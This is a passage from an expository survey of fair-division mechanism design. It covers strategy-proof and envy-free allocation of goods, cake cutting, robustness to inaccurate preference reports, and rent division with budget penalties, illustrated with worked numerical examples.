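In an efficient and envy-free allocation, Clara gets only coffee, because she values it relatively more, and Emil gets the tea and the remaining coffee. Each must also get at least half of the total value, as they judge it. Coffee makes up 80% of the value to Clara and 60% to Emil, so she needs at least 62.5% of the coffee and can have at most 83.3% without Emil envying her. If the rule gives her less than 83.3%, she can claim that coffee makes up only slightly more than 60% of the value to her, and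 her share rises to nearly 83.3%. If the rule gives her 83.3%, Emil can claim that coffee makes up nearly 80% of the value to him, and her share falls to about 63%. *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of case, with two people and two goods, to prove that no truthful mechanism always produces envy-free and efficient allocations.

Economists reached still stronger results by weakening the fairness requirement. *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schummer 1999) traces these results for two people. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that no strategy-proof and efficient rule gives both people allocations they prefer to what they started with. In 1991, Lin Zhou proved that every strategy-proof and efficient rule always gives all the goods to the same person. Schummer showed in 1997 that this holds even if D contains only linear preferences,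 each of which can be described by a single number when there are two goods.

With three or more people, some strange rules avoid dictatorship. In one that Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein described in 1981, one person never gets anything, but her report determines which of the others gets everything. Cho and Thomson (2023) exclude such rules in *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences* by requiring that people with the same preferences get shares they find equally good. They prove that, for any number of people with linear preferences, no efficient and strategy-proof rule meets this requirement.

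An impossibility like theirs carries over to every larger domain. If a rule for a larger domain had all three properties, it would keep them when restricted to linear reports, just as cake-cutting rules stay strategy-proof and envy-free when the domain shrinks. This would contradict the theorem. An impossibility is therefore stronger when proved for a smaller domain. Dictatorship theorems need an extra step, because a rule could be dictatorial whenever all reports are linear and behave differently otherwise. Schummer proved that step for larger domains in which people always want more of each good.

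Other small domains need their own proofs if they do not contain the linear preferences. Ju (2000) identifies properties of a domain that force dictatorship for two people, and applies them to risk-averse people who share risks and to people who trade consumption today for consumption later. But some small domains do not force dictatorship. On a shared computer cluster, each job may need processors and memory in a fixed ratio, so users, unlike Clara and Emil, cannot make up for less of one with more of the other. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, note that Dominant Resource Fairness, a rule that tries to make the worst-off user as well off as possible, is truthful for such preferences.

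### Indivisible goods: one, two and three values

For indivisible goods without money, researchers have located the boundary fairly precisely. They assume additive values and restrict the values a person may assign to an item. The table covers truthful rules, meaning strategy-proof ones in this literature. In a lottery, truthful reporting need only maximize a person's expected value, but the allocation must be fair in every draw.

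| Values allowed for an item | Fixed rule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | EF1 and efficient | EF1 and efficient |
| Two fixed values, such as 1 and 2 | efficient without dictatorship; with EF1 as well, open | EF1 and efficient |
| Three fixed values | efficient only with dictatorship (two people) | for some values, none that is efficient and nearly envy-free |
| Any | none that is EF1 (two people, five or more items, all handed out) | EF1 for two people |

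With yes-or-no values, the maximum Nash welfare rule picks the allocation that maximizes the product of people's values and breaks ties in a fixed way. Daniel Halpern and colleagues, and independently Moshe Babaioff and colleagues, proved that this rule is truthful, EF1 and efficient. Babaioff's group also extended the result to people for whom each further item is worth either 0 or 1, depending on what they already have, such as a volunteer who can use any number of shifts but only one per day.

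Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, show that the same rule can reward misreporting when items can have two positive values. Suppose Greta and Lars divide six items. Greta values two of them at 2 each and the other four at 1 each, and Lars values all six at 1 each. If both report truthfully, the largest product of their total values is 4 × 4 = 16, with Greta getting her two favourites and Lars the rest. If Greta claims that a third item is also worth 2 to her, the largest product is 6 × 3 = 18, and she gets three items whose true value to her is 5 instead of 4.

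Bu and Tao repair the rule in three steps. First, they treat each high value as 1 and each low value as 0, and maximize Nash welfare. Next, they take items from anyone who has more than an equal number. Finally, they share out the remaining items by lottery until everyone expects the same number of items. Greta gets her two favourites and one of the other four, drawn at random, which is again worth 5. If she exaggerates the value of a third item, she gets that one for certain, but her items are still worth 5. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) proves a similar result for unpleasant tasks. Bu and Tao conjecture that no fixed rule can do the same for two values.

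Their impossibility theorem for three values, here 0, 0.02 and 1, holds even for lotteries. For EF1, the proof can use 200 items, 100 red and 100 blue. Suppose some lottery is truthful and every allocation it can draw is efficient and EF1.

1. If Greta and Lars both value red items at 1 and blue ones at 0, each gets 50 red items in every draw.
2. Now let Greta value blue items at 0.02. Efficiency gives her all of them, which is worth 2 to her. She could have reported as in step 1, so she must also get at least 48 red items on average.
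3. Let her instead value blue items at 1 and red ones at 0.02. She still gets all the blue ones. Because she could have reported as in step 2, she still gets at least 48 red ones on average, although she hardly wants them. Lars gets at most 52.
4. Finally, let Lars value blue items at 0.02. He cannot get more than 52 red ones on average, or he would have claimed this in step 3. With colours and people exchanged, the same argument shows that Greta gets at most 52 blue items on average, so Lars gets at least 48.

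Greta now wants mainly blue and Lars mainly red, so in an efficient draw he can have a blue item only if he has all the red ones. This must happen in at least 48% of draws. His average is at most 52 red items, so in some other draw he must have fewer than eight red items and no blue ones, while Greta has everything else. This is far from EF1. Bu and Tao prove that, with enough items, the same failure occurs for any fixed number of items that one may add to the envious person's bundle or remove from the other.

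In *Getting More by Knowing Less*, Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023) prove that serial dictatorship is the only fixed rule that is truthful and efficient when two people value each item at 0, x or y. Under this rule, one person takes everything they value and the other gets the leftovers. The result holds even under a weak form of efficiency, but not if people are limited to two values.

### Unrestricted additive values

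*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2018) shows that giving up efficiency to avoid dictatorship is not enough to guarantee EF1 if two people can report any additive values and the rule has to hand out every item. In that paper, a person controls a set of items if they always get the whole set when they report that each item in it is worth more than everything outside it combined. Under a truthful rule, exactly one of the two people controls each single item, but a person can control two items separately without controlling them as a pair. If Greta controlled a pair, she would get both items whenever both people valued each of them far more than everything else combined, and EF1 would fail.

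If there are three or more items and nobody controls a pair, only very simple rules remain. Each item is on Greta's list or on Lars's, each person gets their favourite item from their own list, and the rest of the list goes to the other person. With five items, one list has at least three. Suppose items a, b and c are on Greta's list and d and e are on Lars's. Greta values a, b, c and d equally and hardly cares about e. If Lars takes d, she gets only one of the four items she values and he gets the other three, so she envies him even after one of his items is removed.

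In this setting, the rules that are truthful and guarantee some fairness depend only on how people rank the items. Widening D from rankings to numerical values therefore doesn't help the designer, except perhaps in breaking ties.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, extend the negative result to any number of people and allow rules that leave items over. They require that the names of the items don't matter and that nobody can change another person's share without changing their own. The only truthful rules that meet these requirements have people take turns in a fixed order, each picking a fixed number of items. Their richness condition requires D to contain all lexicographic preferences, in which each item matters more than all lower-ranked items together. It also requires that renaming the items in any preference in D gives another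 preference in D. Additive valuations without ties meet this condition. With three or more items, two-valued ones do not, because two values can't express a lexicographic ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

A theorem from August 2026 shows that a domain can be very large and still permit a good rule. In *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations*, Shah and Verma (2026) let each person declare any collection of bundles acceptable and the rest unacceptable. With five items there are 31 non-empty bundles and so more than two billion possible reports, compared with 32 if people say yes or no to single items. Provided that nobody finds an empty bundle acceptable, one rule gives as many people as possible an acceptable bundle, uses as few items as possible to do so, and breaks the remaining ties in a fixed way. This rule is efficient and satisfies a condition at least as strong as EF1,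 and no group can lie so that all its members gain. The domain is still restricted, because people cannot report that they prefer one acceptable bundle to another.

### Cutting a cake

In cake cutting, the good is the interval from 0 to 1, and a person's preference is a density that gives the value per unit of length at each point. A piecewise uniform density has only one positive height, so a person values all the parts they want equally per unit of length and the rest at zero. A piecewise constant density is a step function whose steps can have different heights.

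For piecewise uniform densities, Yiling Chen, John Lai, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia found a truthful, envy-free and efficient rule for any number of people. With two people, it discards what neither wants, gives each what only they want, and divides the rest to make their total lengths as equal as possible. Suppose Greta wants the first 8 centimetres of a 12-centimetre cake and Lars wants the last 8. She gets the first 4, he gets the last 4, and they split the middle 4 equally, so each has 6. If Greta denies that she wants the first 2 centimetres, she loses them and gets only one more centimetre of the middle, so she ends up with 5. If she claims parts that she doesn't want, she still gets 6 centimetres but may not want all of them.

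The rule relies on throwing some of the cake away, but for two people, Xiaohui Bei and colleagues found a truthful and envy-free rule that hands out the whole cake.

Biaoshuai Tao proved in 2022 that no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional for piecewise constant densities, even with two people. A proportional rule gives each of the two at least half of the cake by their own valuation. Envy-free rules that hand out the whole cake are proportional, so they can't be truthful either. The theorem still applies if everybody values every part of the cake and the rule may discard some of it. Earlier impossibility results needed further conditions, such as connected pieces. Whether the theorem holds for three or more people appears to be open.

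A designer dividing coffee and tea can give everybody an equal share of each good. That rule is truthful and envy-free, though usually inefficient. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) points out that cake cutting is different, because the reports determine where one "good" ends and the next begins, whereas the coffee and the tea exist before anybody reports.

For example, a rule might divide the cake into sections wherever somebody's reported density changes, then give Greta the left half and Lars the right half of each section. Greta values every part of the cake equally. Lars wants only the last 6 of the 12 centimetres. If he reports this, there are two sections, and he gets 3 centimetres that he wants and 3 that he does not. If he claims to value every part equally, there is one section, and he gets all 6 centimetres that he wants.

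The choice between the two classes matters because only step functions can approximate every density. With enough narrow steps, they can give every possible piece almost exactly the right value. How much the remaining error can affect the outcome is a separate question. No piecewise uniform density closely matches the preferences of a person who likes the left half of the cake twice as much as the right. If she reports that she wants the whole cake, she may get the right half, which she values at a third of the cake. If she reports that she wants only the left half and the other person wants everything, she gets all of the left half, which she values at two thirds. As with Marta's room values, both answers are sincere in some way, and the guarantee of truthfulness covers neither.

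### Keeping the domain and giving up something else

The case for narrow domains weakens if the designer can relax one of the other demands, for example by using a lottery. To divide a cake, the designer can collect the full densities, compute n pieces that are each worth one nth of the cake to every person according to the reports, and assign them at random. Each person's expected share is one nth of the cake's value to them whatever they report, so lying gains nothing, and an honest person gets exactly this share in every draw. The drawback is that no one benefits from differences in taste.

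For indivisible goods and unrestricted additive values, *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (September 2026) presents a lottery that guarantees each person a constant fraction of their maximin share in every draw, however many people there are. A person's maximin share is what they could secure by dividing the items into as many bundles as there are people and getting the worst one. Before the draw, nobody expects to envy anyone. Among deterministic truthful rules for two people that hand out all the items, the best guarantees only a tenth of the maximin share when there are 20 items, and less with more. Bu and Tao's earlier lottery guaranteed only 1/n of the maximin share for n people.

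Alternatively, the designer can weaken the truthfulness requirement. Gkatzelis and colleagues require only that honesty be the best strategy on average, given what a person believes about the others. They assume that each person considers every ranking of the items equally likely for each other person. A variant of Round-Robin is then truthful in this weaker sense and always EF1, although Amanatidis and colleagues had shown that no fixed rule can be EF1 and truthful in the strict sense. Gkatzelis and colleagues also construct a proportional cake-cutting rule for piecewise constant densities on a similar assumption. The assumption about rankings fails when everybody knows which items are popular, and a participant can then profit again by taking the popular ones first.

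Cole and colleagues keep strict truthfulness on a very wide domain, which includes every preference under which doubling a bundle doubles its value, by throwing some goods away. Their rule finds the allocation that maximizes the product of people's values, then lets each person keep only a fraction of their share. The more a person's presence reduces the others' values, the smaller the fraction. With Clara and Emil, the first step gives Clara 83.3% of the coffee, worth two thirds of the total to her, and gives Emil the rest, worth exactly half of the total to him. Emil would have had everything without Clara, so her presence halves his value and she keeps half of her share. By the same calculation, he keeps two thirds of his.

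Clara's final value is therefore her true value for her share times Emil's reported value for his. If she reports honestly, the rule maximizes this product, so she cannot gain by lying. Everyone is guaranteed at least 1/e, or about 37%, of what the first step gives them. No truthful rule can guarantee more than half, even if all preferences are linear.

The waste can be considerable. Clara and Emil each end up with a third of the total value, whereas splitting both goods equally would have given each a half. Cole and colleagues' rule does better when tastes differ. If ten people each want a different good, it gives each person all of the good they want, whereas an equal split would give each a tenth of it.

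Schummer relaxes strategy-proofness itself, assuming that people won't bother to lie for a very small gain. For two people with linear preferences, he allows gains from lying worth up to a small amount ε of one good. For any ε above zero, many more efficient rules become available, and the set of these rules does not shrink back to dictatorship as ε approaches zero. One person must still get almost all of the first good, but the division of the second can vary freely. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on requiring exact strategy-proofness, although the rules that escape it remain very unequal.

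## Whether a small error in the report stays small in the outcome

The three views differ on how much harm it does when people can only approximate their preferences, what drawbacks a wider domain has, and whether people can use one. The first question determines how much the other two matter. If the harm is always small, a designer can keep a narrow domain and ask people to report the closest preferences it allows. But if a slight mismatch can ruin the outcome, even a wide domain may not be enough.

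### Two bounds on the harm

Let u(x) be a person's true utility from a share x, and w(x) the utility that a report w assigns to it, both in dollars. The distance between u and w is the largest gap |u(x) − w(x)| over all shares the person might get or might compare with their own. Adding a constant to w doesn't change the preference it describes, so we choose the constant that makes this gap smallest. Let e be the distance from u to the closest report in D.

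Suppose somebody gives this closest report, and the rule picks an allocation that is envy-free by the reports. Let a be their own share and b another person's. Then

u(a) ≥ w(a) − e ≥ w(b) − e ≥ u(b) − 2e.

The middle step holds because there is no envy under the report, and the other two steps follow from the definition of e. So the person's true envy is at most 2e.

The same chain bounds regret under a rule that is strategy-proof on D. With the other people's reports fixed, let a be the share a person gets from the closest report and b the share they would get from some other report in D. Strategy-proofness on D means w(a) ≥ w(b), so the other report would have been better by at most 2e. Both bounds hold even if the other participants are not honest.

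In Marta's flat, the relevant shares are the three rooms at rents up to 700 dollars. Her penalty for going over budget is zero at rents up to 500 dollars and 200r at 700. A quasi-linear report counts every dollar the same, so for any one room, the gap between her true and reported utility must change by 200r between rents of 500 and 700 dollars. The closest report gives her true room values and is off by 100r in one direction at rents up to 500 and by 100r in the other direction at 700. So e is 100r and the bound on her envy is 200r. She envied the roommate in the middle room by exactly that amount, so no general bound can be lower than 2e.

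The report closest to the truth by this measure isn't necessarily the one she should give. When r is 0.5, her room values are 50 dollars from the truth and her indifference list of 652, 519 and 329 dollars is about 88 dollars from it, but the list has the better worst case. This is because the measure counts errors at all rents equally, and the list is exactly right about the rents at which she could do worst.

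### Domains with a gap and domains without one

Every quasi-linear report is at least 100r away from Marta's preference, and r can be any positive number. This gap is wider for people who find it harder to exceed their budgets. Other domains are dense, meaning that they contain a report within any positive distance ε of every preference in U. In cake cutting, step functions are dense but piecewise uniform densities are not. On a dense domain, the two bounds imply that a designer can keep the harm to an approximating participant below any chosen amount by allowing longer reports. Rounding does little harm for the same reason. If a website accepts only whole dollars, a person with quasi-linear preferences can round each room value to within 50 cents of the truth, so they will envy nobody by more than a dollar.

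An error that is small for each item can still be large for a bundle, because the errors add up. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, study n people with additive values who divide m indivisible items. Each reported value may be wrong by up to ε, and no item is worth more than b to anyone. If the designer runs Round-Robin on the reports, nobody's true envy exceeds

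2ε⌈m/n⌉ + b,

where ⌈m/n⌉ is the largest number of items that anyone receives. The first term is the 2e of the earlier bound, since a bundle of ⌈m/n⌉ items can be misjudged by ε on each. The second is there because Round-Robin is only envy-free up to one good.

With two people, 20 items worth between 0 and 1, and errors of up to 0.05, the bound on envy is 2. No deterministic method that hands out all the items can guarantee envy below 2εm/n, which is 1 here. Suppose both people report 0.5 for every item and the method gives each of them ten. One person's true values may be 0.45 for each item they received and 0.55 for each item the other person received, so they envy the other person by 1. An uneven split would allow even more envy.

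If somebody overstates or understates the value of every item by the same amount, the bound for Round-Robin doesn't change, because everybody gets almost the same number of items. Dang and colleagues use this to replace numerical questions with comparisons. The designer repeatedly asks each person which of two items they prefer and estimates values from the answers. The answers reveal differences in value but not the average value, which Round-Robin doesn't use.

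Random errors do less damage than worst-case errors. Suppose that all true values come independently from one distribution and all errors from another, and that the designer gives each item to whoever reports the highest value for it. If there are enough items per person, the probability that the result is envy-free by true values approaches one as the number of items grows, however large the errors are. This is because a higher report still means a higher true value on average, and over many items this difference outweighs the random variation. But Marta's error is systematic, because a quasi-linear report always understates how much she minds an expensive room, so she cannot count on it averaging out.

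### Where the outcome jumps

The two bounds limit only the losses of the person who approximates. A person who is nearly indifferent between two options loses little by taking either, but the choice may matter a great deal to a seller or another participant.

Suppose a firm sells a basic and a premium version of a program that costs nothing to copy. It believes that half its customers are professionals, who value the premium version at 100 dollars and the basic one at 60, and half are amateurs, who value either at 40. Its best prices are 40 dollars for the basic version and 80 for the premium one. Professionals then get a surplus of 20 dollars from either version. If they choose the premium one, the firm earns 60 dollars per customer on average.

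Now suppose professionals really value the premium version at 99.99 dollars. They prefer the basic version by one cent, so everybody buys it and the firm earns 40 dollars per customer. The firm loses a third of its revenue, and it would lose just as much if its error were a thousandth of a cent. The professionals are almost as well off as the firm expected.

*Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010) studies this problem in general. A seller has a model with a limited set of buyer types and knows only the maximum distance between the true types and the model. In a best menu, some buyer type is always indifferent between what it buys and an alternative. When buyers differ in more than one respect, the alternative may be a very different product, so a tiny change in preferences can greatly change what people buy. A seller who simply uses the best menu for the model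 can suffer "large and non-vanishing losses" (Madarász and Prat, 2017, *Sellers with misspecified models*).

The firm can solve the problem by giving back a fixed share of its profit on each version. With 1% off, the prices are 79.20 and 39.60 dollars, professionals prefer the premium version by 39 cents, and the firm earns 59.40 dollars per customer. Taking a dollar off both prices would not work, because the premium version would still cost 40 dollars more.

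Madarász and Prat work out how large this share, τ, should be. Here e and the seller's profit are both fractions of the greatest possible profit.

1. The model's buyer liked the intended product at least as much as any other at the original prices. A true buyer within e of this type can therefore prefer the other product by at most 2e before the discounts.
2. If the true buyer switches to a less profitable product, the switch must be worth it despite the smaller discount. The difference in discounts, τ times the difference in profit, is then at most 2e, so the seller loses at most 2e/τ from the switch.
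3. The discount itself costs at most τ. The sum τ + 2e/τ is smallest when τ = √(2e), where it equals 2√(2e).

The seller has to apply this argument twice to compare the result with the best menu for the true buyers, so the total loss is at most 4√(2e). This loss vanishes slowly as the model improves. An error of one ten-thousandth of the greatest possible profit still allows a loss of almost 6% of that profit. Madarász and Prat also show that adjusting the prices of the model's best menu without such profit-sharing leaves a loss that does not vanish. Their results also cover a seller who knows the true preferences but uses a smaller set of types so that buyers have less to communicate, as does a designer who chooses a narrow D.

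Some approximations lose only a bounded amount of revenue. In an auction of one item, where each bidder reports a single number, the revenue-maximizing rule uses the full probability distribution of each bidder's value. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) describes a simpler family of auctions in which each bidder has t reserve prices. The bidder who clears the most of their own reserves wins, with ties going to the higher bid. With one reserve per bidder, the auction earns at least half the maximum expected revenue under a standard condition on the distributions. If values lie between 0 and 1, a number of reserves proportional to 1/ε brings the expected revenue within ε of the maximum.

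### Tolerating small gains from lying

By the second bound, if D comes within e of every preference in U, a rule that is strategy-proof on D is almost strategy-proof for everybody in U. The rules that Schummer found by tolerating small gains from lying show what "almost" lets in. Take Clara and Emil again, with 10 kilos of coffee and 10 of tea, and ignore any gain from lying that is worth no more than 10 grams of coffee. The following efficient rule then qualifies:

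- If Emil values coffee relative to tea at least as highly as Clara does, he gets 20 grams of coffee and she gets everything else.
- If he values it less highly, she gets all the coffee, and he gets as much tea as she finds equal in value to 10 grams of coffee.

If a kilo of coffee is worth four kilos of tea to Clara and less than that to Emil, Emil gets 40 grams of tea. If a kilo of coffee is worth a thousand kilos of tea to her, he gets all the tea. Exact strategy-proofness would always leave one of them with nothing. When the tolerance falls to 1 gram, Emil can still get all the tea, but only if Clara's taste for coffee is ten times as extreme.

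This discontinuity is of limited use. Schummer proves that, when gains are measured in coffee, no efficient rule within the tolerance is better for the disadvantaged person, so with ordinary tastes Emil gets only a few grams. In the revised version of the paper, Schummer finds a similar jump for votes that choose lotteries over candidates, but the rule always selects a lottery close to one particular voter's favourite.

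### How much simple bids can lose

In auctions of many items, the closest admissible report is often far from the truth. Suppose a bidder wants only one of ten items and values any of them at 10 dollars, but can only report a separate value for each item. The closest additive report puts 1 dollar on each and is still off by 4.50 dollars, so the second bound allows a regret of 9 dollars. This guarantee is nearly worthless, but equilibrium analysis gives a much better one.

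Suppose each item goes to the highest bidder for it, who pays their bid, and all the auctions take place at once. If values are submodular, any bundle's value can be split among its items so that every smaller part of the bundle is worth at least the sum of its shares. Consider the bundle that a bidder would get in the best allocation. The bidder could deviate by bidding half of each item's share. On every item, they would either win and gain half the share, or find that somebody else already bids at least that much. In equilibrium, their utility is therefore at least half the value of the bundle minus the prices of its items. Added up over all bidders, this means that

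total utility + total payments ≥ ½ × the greatest possible welfare.

The left-hand side is the welfare of the equilibrium, because payments only move money from bidders to the seller.

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen report that a refined analysis raises the guarantee to about 63% for submodular values. For all subadditive values, the guarantee is 50%, including when bidders know only the distributions of one another's values, provided the values are independent. They call an auction simple if the number of bids per person grows polynomially with the number of items m, say as m or m², which is far fewer than it takes to describe a full valuation. No simple auction can guarantee more than 50% for subadditive values.

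The argument fails for complementary items, because part of a bundle may be worth nothing. A telephone company may need licences for all of California and have no use for only half of them. If it bids on each licence separately, it risks paying for a set it cannot use, which auction theorists call the exposure problem. When many items complement one another, separate auctions can have equilibria with less than 1% of the greatest possible welfare. With unrestricted valuations, no family of simple auctions guarantees any fixed fraction of that welfare.

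*On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) studies a mechanism that computes market-clearing prices from people's reports. Such prices may not exist unless the reported valuations satisfy gross substitutes, under which a higher price for one item never reduces a person's demand for the others, so the designer restricts D to these valuations. If nobody bids in a way that could make them pay more than their items are worth, every equilibrium has at least a quarter of the greatest possible welfare. Equilibria are also approximately efficient when the true values are submodular but outside D, and even when people may report only additive valuations.

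| True values | Admissible reports | Share of the greatest welfare guaranteed in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | one bid per item | about 63% |
| Subadditive | one bid per item | 50%, the most any simple auction guarantees |
| Gross substitutes | gross substitutes, no risky bids | 25% |
| Any, including complements | any simple format | none |

These figures are worst cases, and actual auctions may do much better. But they assume that bidders reach an equilibrium, so they do more to support the view that a report is only a message than to help an honest bidder. The guarantee of Babaioff and colleagues also depends on how much risk bidders accept, and falls from a quarter to a sixth if they are willing to pay up to twice what their items are worth.

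A narrow domain is also a disadvantage when bidders' values are correlated. The person who wants any one of ten items must either bid high on several and risk paying for more than one, or bid cautiously and reveal little. Separate bids are known to perform very badly in such cases. If people can report their true valuations, the guarantee of a quarter also holds under correlation. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that letting bidders express their true values is crucial when values are correlated.

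### Choosing outcomes that tolerate errors

A designer can also keep D unchanged and choose, among the outcomes that the reports allow, one that stays fair if the reports are slightly wrong. *Robust Rent Division* (Peters, Procaccia and Zhu, 2022) does this for rent. In its main example, three roommates share a rent of $1,000.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's values | 300 | 400 | 300 |
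| Bob's values | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| Charlie's values | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Rents under Spliddit's rule | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Rents under the robust rule | 200 | 450 | 350 |

Alice gets room 1, Bob room 2 and Charlie room 3 in every envy-free allocation. Spliddit's rule gives each a surplus of 200 dollars. Bob would also have a surplus of 200 in Alice's room, so he envies her if a defect lowers his value for his own room from 700 to 600. Critch had already objected in a 2015 blog post, *Robust Rental Harmony*, that existing tools tend to choose prices "on the boundary of envy", and had written a program to move prices away from that boundary.

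The slack of an allocation is the smallest margin by which anybody prefers their own room at its rent to any other room at its rent. If the slack is s and a person's report is within e of the truth, then by the argument for the first bound their true envy is at most 2e − s, so they envy nobody if e is at most s/2. The robust rule, called lexislack, makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. In the example, it achieves a slack of 150 dollars, which is enough that Bob still envies nobody after his discovery. A computer can find the allocation quickly, and if the rule permits several allocations, they all give each person the same utility.

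The robust rents also help when people have preferences they cannot report. Suppose Bob has a soft budget of 400 dollars and r is 0.5. At Spliddit's rents, he pays 500, his true utility is 150 and he envies Alice by 50 dollars. At the robust rents, he pays 450 and his utility is 225, more than the 100 he would get from Alice's room. But Alice's surplus falls from 200 to 100 dollars, while Bob's and Charlie's reported surpluses rise to 250, so the designer gives up the aim of favouring the worst-off.

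Peters and colleagues also consider random errors. The designer simulates many noisy versions of the reported values and looks for the allocation that is envy-free in the most simulations or has the least envy on average. The number of simulations needed for a nearly optimal choice grows only moderately with the number of roommates. Finding the best allocation for a given set of simulations is NP-hard, but standard software took a few seconds for four roommates and 100 simulations.

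They tested these rules on 1,000 randomly chosen problems from Spliddit, with simulated errors of up to about 9% of each value. Lexislack and the two simulation-based rules performed similarly, and all three produced envy-free results much more often than Spliddit's own rule, with much less envy on average. When they checked the rules on fresh simulations, most of the advantage of the simulation-based rules over lexislack disappeared. The rule designed to maximize the chance of envy-freeness achieved it less often than lexislack, which suggests that 100 simulations were too few. Rules tuned to one kind of noise also did poorly under another, whereas lexislack did well under every kind tested, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of errors people make.

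The noise in the tests did not depend on the rents, but a person with a budget misjudges exactly those rooms that turn out to be expensive. The tests also took the reports as given, and Peters and colleagues leave open how easily people can manipulate lexislack. If everybody is strategic, Velez's theorem on quasi-linear reports applies to lexislack as it does to any other envy-free rule. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same as under Spliddit's rule, so the benefits of lexislack go to people who report honestly but make small errors.

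Even they benefit only if the roommates' reported tastes differ. When two people report the same values, the slack is zero in every envy-free allocation. Lexislack can still widen the margins between other pairs, but in Marta's flat the three identical reports leave only one set of envy-free rents. To spare her the 200r of envy, a designer has to let her report something else.

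## What it costs to widen the domain in rent division

Marta needs a form that accepts her earmark. Velez designed one, working out which questions it should ask and how roommates could exploit the new answers. Velez and several computer scientists have also studied how a computer can still find a fair allocation. The choice of questions, the risk of manipulation and the difficulty of computation each limit how far a designer can widen D.

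### The domain B(R) and its questions

In the wider domain, a person's utility from room a at rent p is

u(a, p) = vₐ − p − r · max(0, p − b),

where vₐ is what the room is worth to them, b is the earmark and r is the penalty for each dollar above it. Each person reports the values, b and r. The designer chooses the set R of admissible penalty rates, and Velez calls the resulting domain B(R). R always contains zero, so anyone with a quasi-linear preference can still report it. Otherwise it can be anything from a short list such as 0, 0.5 and 1 to all non-negative numbers.

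Velez interprets r in two ways. If a person borrows the excess, r is the interest rate, so someone who pays 20% on a credit card has an r of 0.2. If they cut other spending instead, r measures the sacrifice, and they may also have a higher limit that they cannot exceed.

The form starts with Spliddit's question and then asks for the earmark. What follows depends on these answers.

If none of the rents the person entered is above the earmark, the form can stop. Nobody pays more for a room than they entered for it, so this person will never go over the earmark. The website can treat their preference as quasi-linear, because leaving out the penalty can only overstate how much they would like other people's rooms.

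If the rents differ and at least one is above the earmark, the form asks what rebate on the cheapest room is as good as one dollar off the most expensive room. Marta's answer was 1.50 dollars. To keep answers inside the domain, the form can list the allowed rebates. If R contains 0, 0.5 and 1, these are 1, 1.50 and 2 dollars.

This question reveals nothing about r if both rooms still cost more than the earmark after the rebates, because a dollar is then worth 1 + r in either room. Suppose Olga enters 600, 500 and 400 dollars and has an earmark of 300. On the form, she must state which rebate on the 400-dollar room is as good as 101 dollars off the 600-dollar room. The first 100 dollars are worth the same to her in both rooms and bring the cheaper room down to her earmark. The 101st dollar off the expensive room is worth 1 + r to her, but a further dollar off the cheaper room is worth only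 1. If r is 0.5, she answers 101.50.

The remaining case is a tenant who enters the same rent for every room, because their choices between rooms cannot reveal r. Velez mentions that the form could offer this tenant lotteries over rents instead, but expects such questions to add more noise than information.

In a coarser version, people report whether going over the earmark would be a low, medium or high burden, and the designer translates each answer into a rate. Experiments or surveys can help set the three rates, since researchers can ask people afterwards whether they envy a roommate. Velez also suggests asking for a credit score or the interest rate at which the person can borrow.

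A website could also use two rounds. It would first ask for strict limits, and would ask how hard it is to exceed them only if no envy-free allocation respected them all. Many people would answer fewer questions, but a strategic roommate would have to consider how the first answers affect the second round. Velez studies the single round, partly because the second round would need the same questions anyway.

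### How an unlimited penalty rate breaks the equilibrium result

Velez proves that the equilibrium theorem for quasi-linear reports can fail on the wider domain if at least three roommates may report any rate they like. The flat below is a numerical example of the construction in the proof.

Sami, Ines and Kofi share a rent of 1,500 dollars. None of them has a budget, and their true preferences are quasi-linear. They use a website that accepts any earmark and any rate.

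| | True values (large, middle, small) | Reported values | Reported earmark | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sami | 720, 420, 360 | 700, 500, 300 | none | 0 |
| Ines | 710, 460, 330 | 748, 395, 357 | 697 | 75 |
| Kofi | 600, 600, 300 | 752, 474, 274 | 698 | 39 |

The website's rule picks the envy-free allocation that is best for Ines according to the reports. If several assignments are possible, it gives Sami the large room, Kofi the middle one and Ines the small one. It does so here, at rents of $700, $500 and $300.

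Sami has a true surplus of 20 dollars and would have 60 in the small room, so he envies Ines by 40. The allocation is also inefficient. If Sami took the small room at 340 dollars and Ines the large one at 660, he would be as well off as before and she would gain 20 dollars.

Yet Sami can gain only 2 dollars by changing his report. Kofi reports that he likes the large room at 700 dollars as much as his own at 500. If the large room became 2 dollars cheaper, Kofi's reported penalty of 78 dollars would disappear, and he would envy Sami unless his own rent fell by 80. The small room's rent would have to rise from 300 to 382 dollars to make up for both reductions. At those rents, Ines is indifferent between all three rooms according to her report, and Sami cannot lower the large room's rent any further. He can have the large room at 698 dollars or the small one at 382, and he no longer wants the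 small one at that price.

Kofi can gain at most 3 dollars by changing his report, and Ines can gain nothing. To bring all possible gains below 3 cents, Ines and Kofi would have to report rates of about 8,000 and 4,000, with suitably adjusted values and earmarks, and the allocation would stay the same. If R has no upper limit, they can make the possible gains arbitrarily small by reporting ever higher rates, so the allocation is a limit Nash equilibrium outcome although it is neither envy-free nor efficient.

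Velez's result shows that *some* envy-free rule has such an outcome, but not that Spliddit's rule, which favours the worst-off person, has one. Still, rules that favour one fixed person are not odd choices, and by several measures they are among the hardest to manipulate. With two roommates, no envy-free rule has this problem, even if they may report any preference in U.

### How a limit on the rate repairs it

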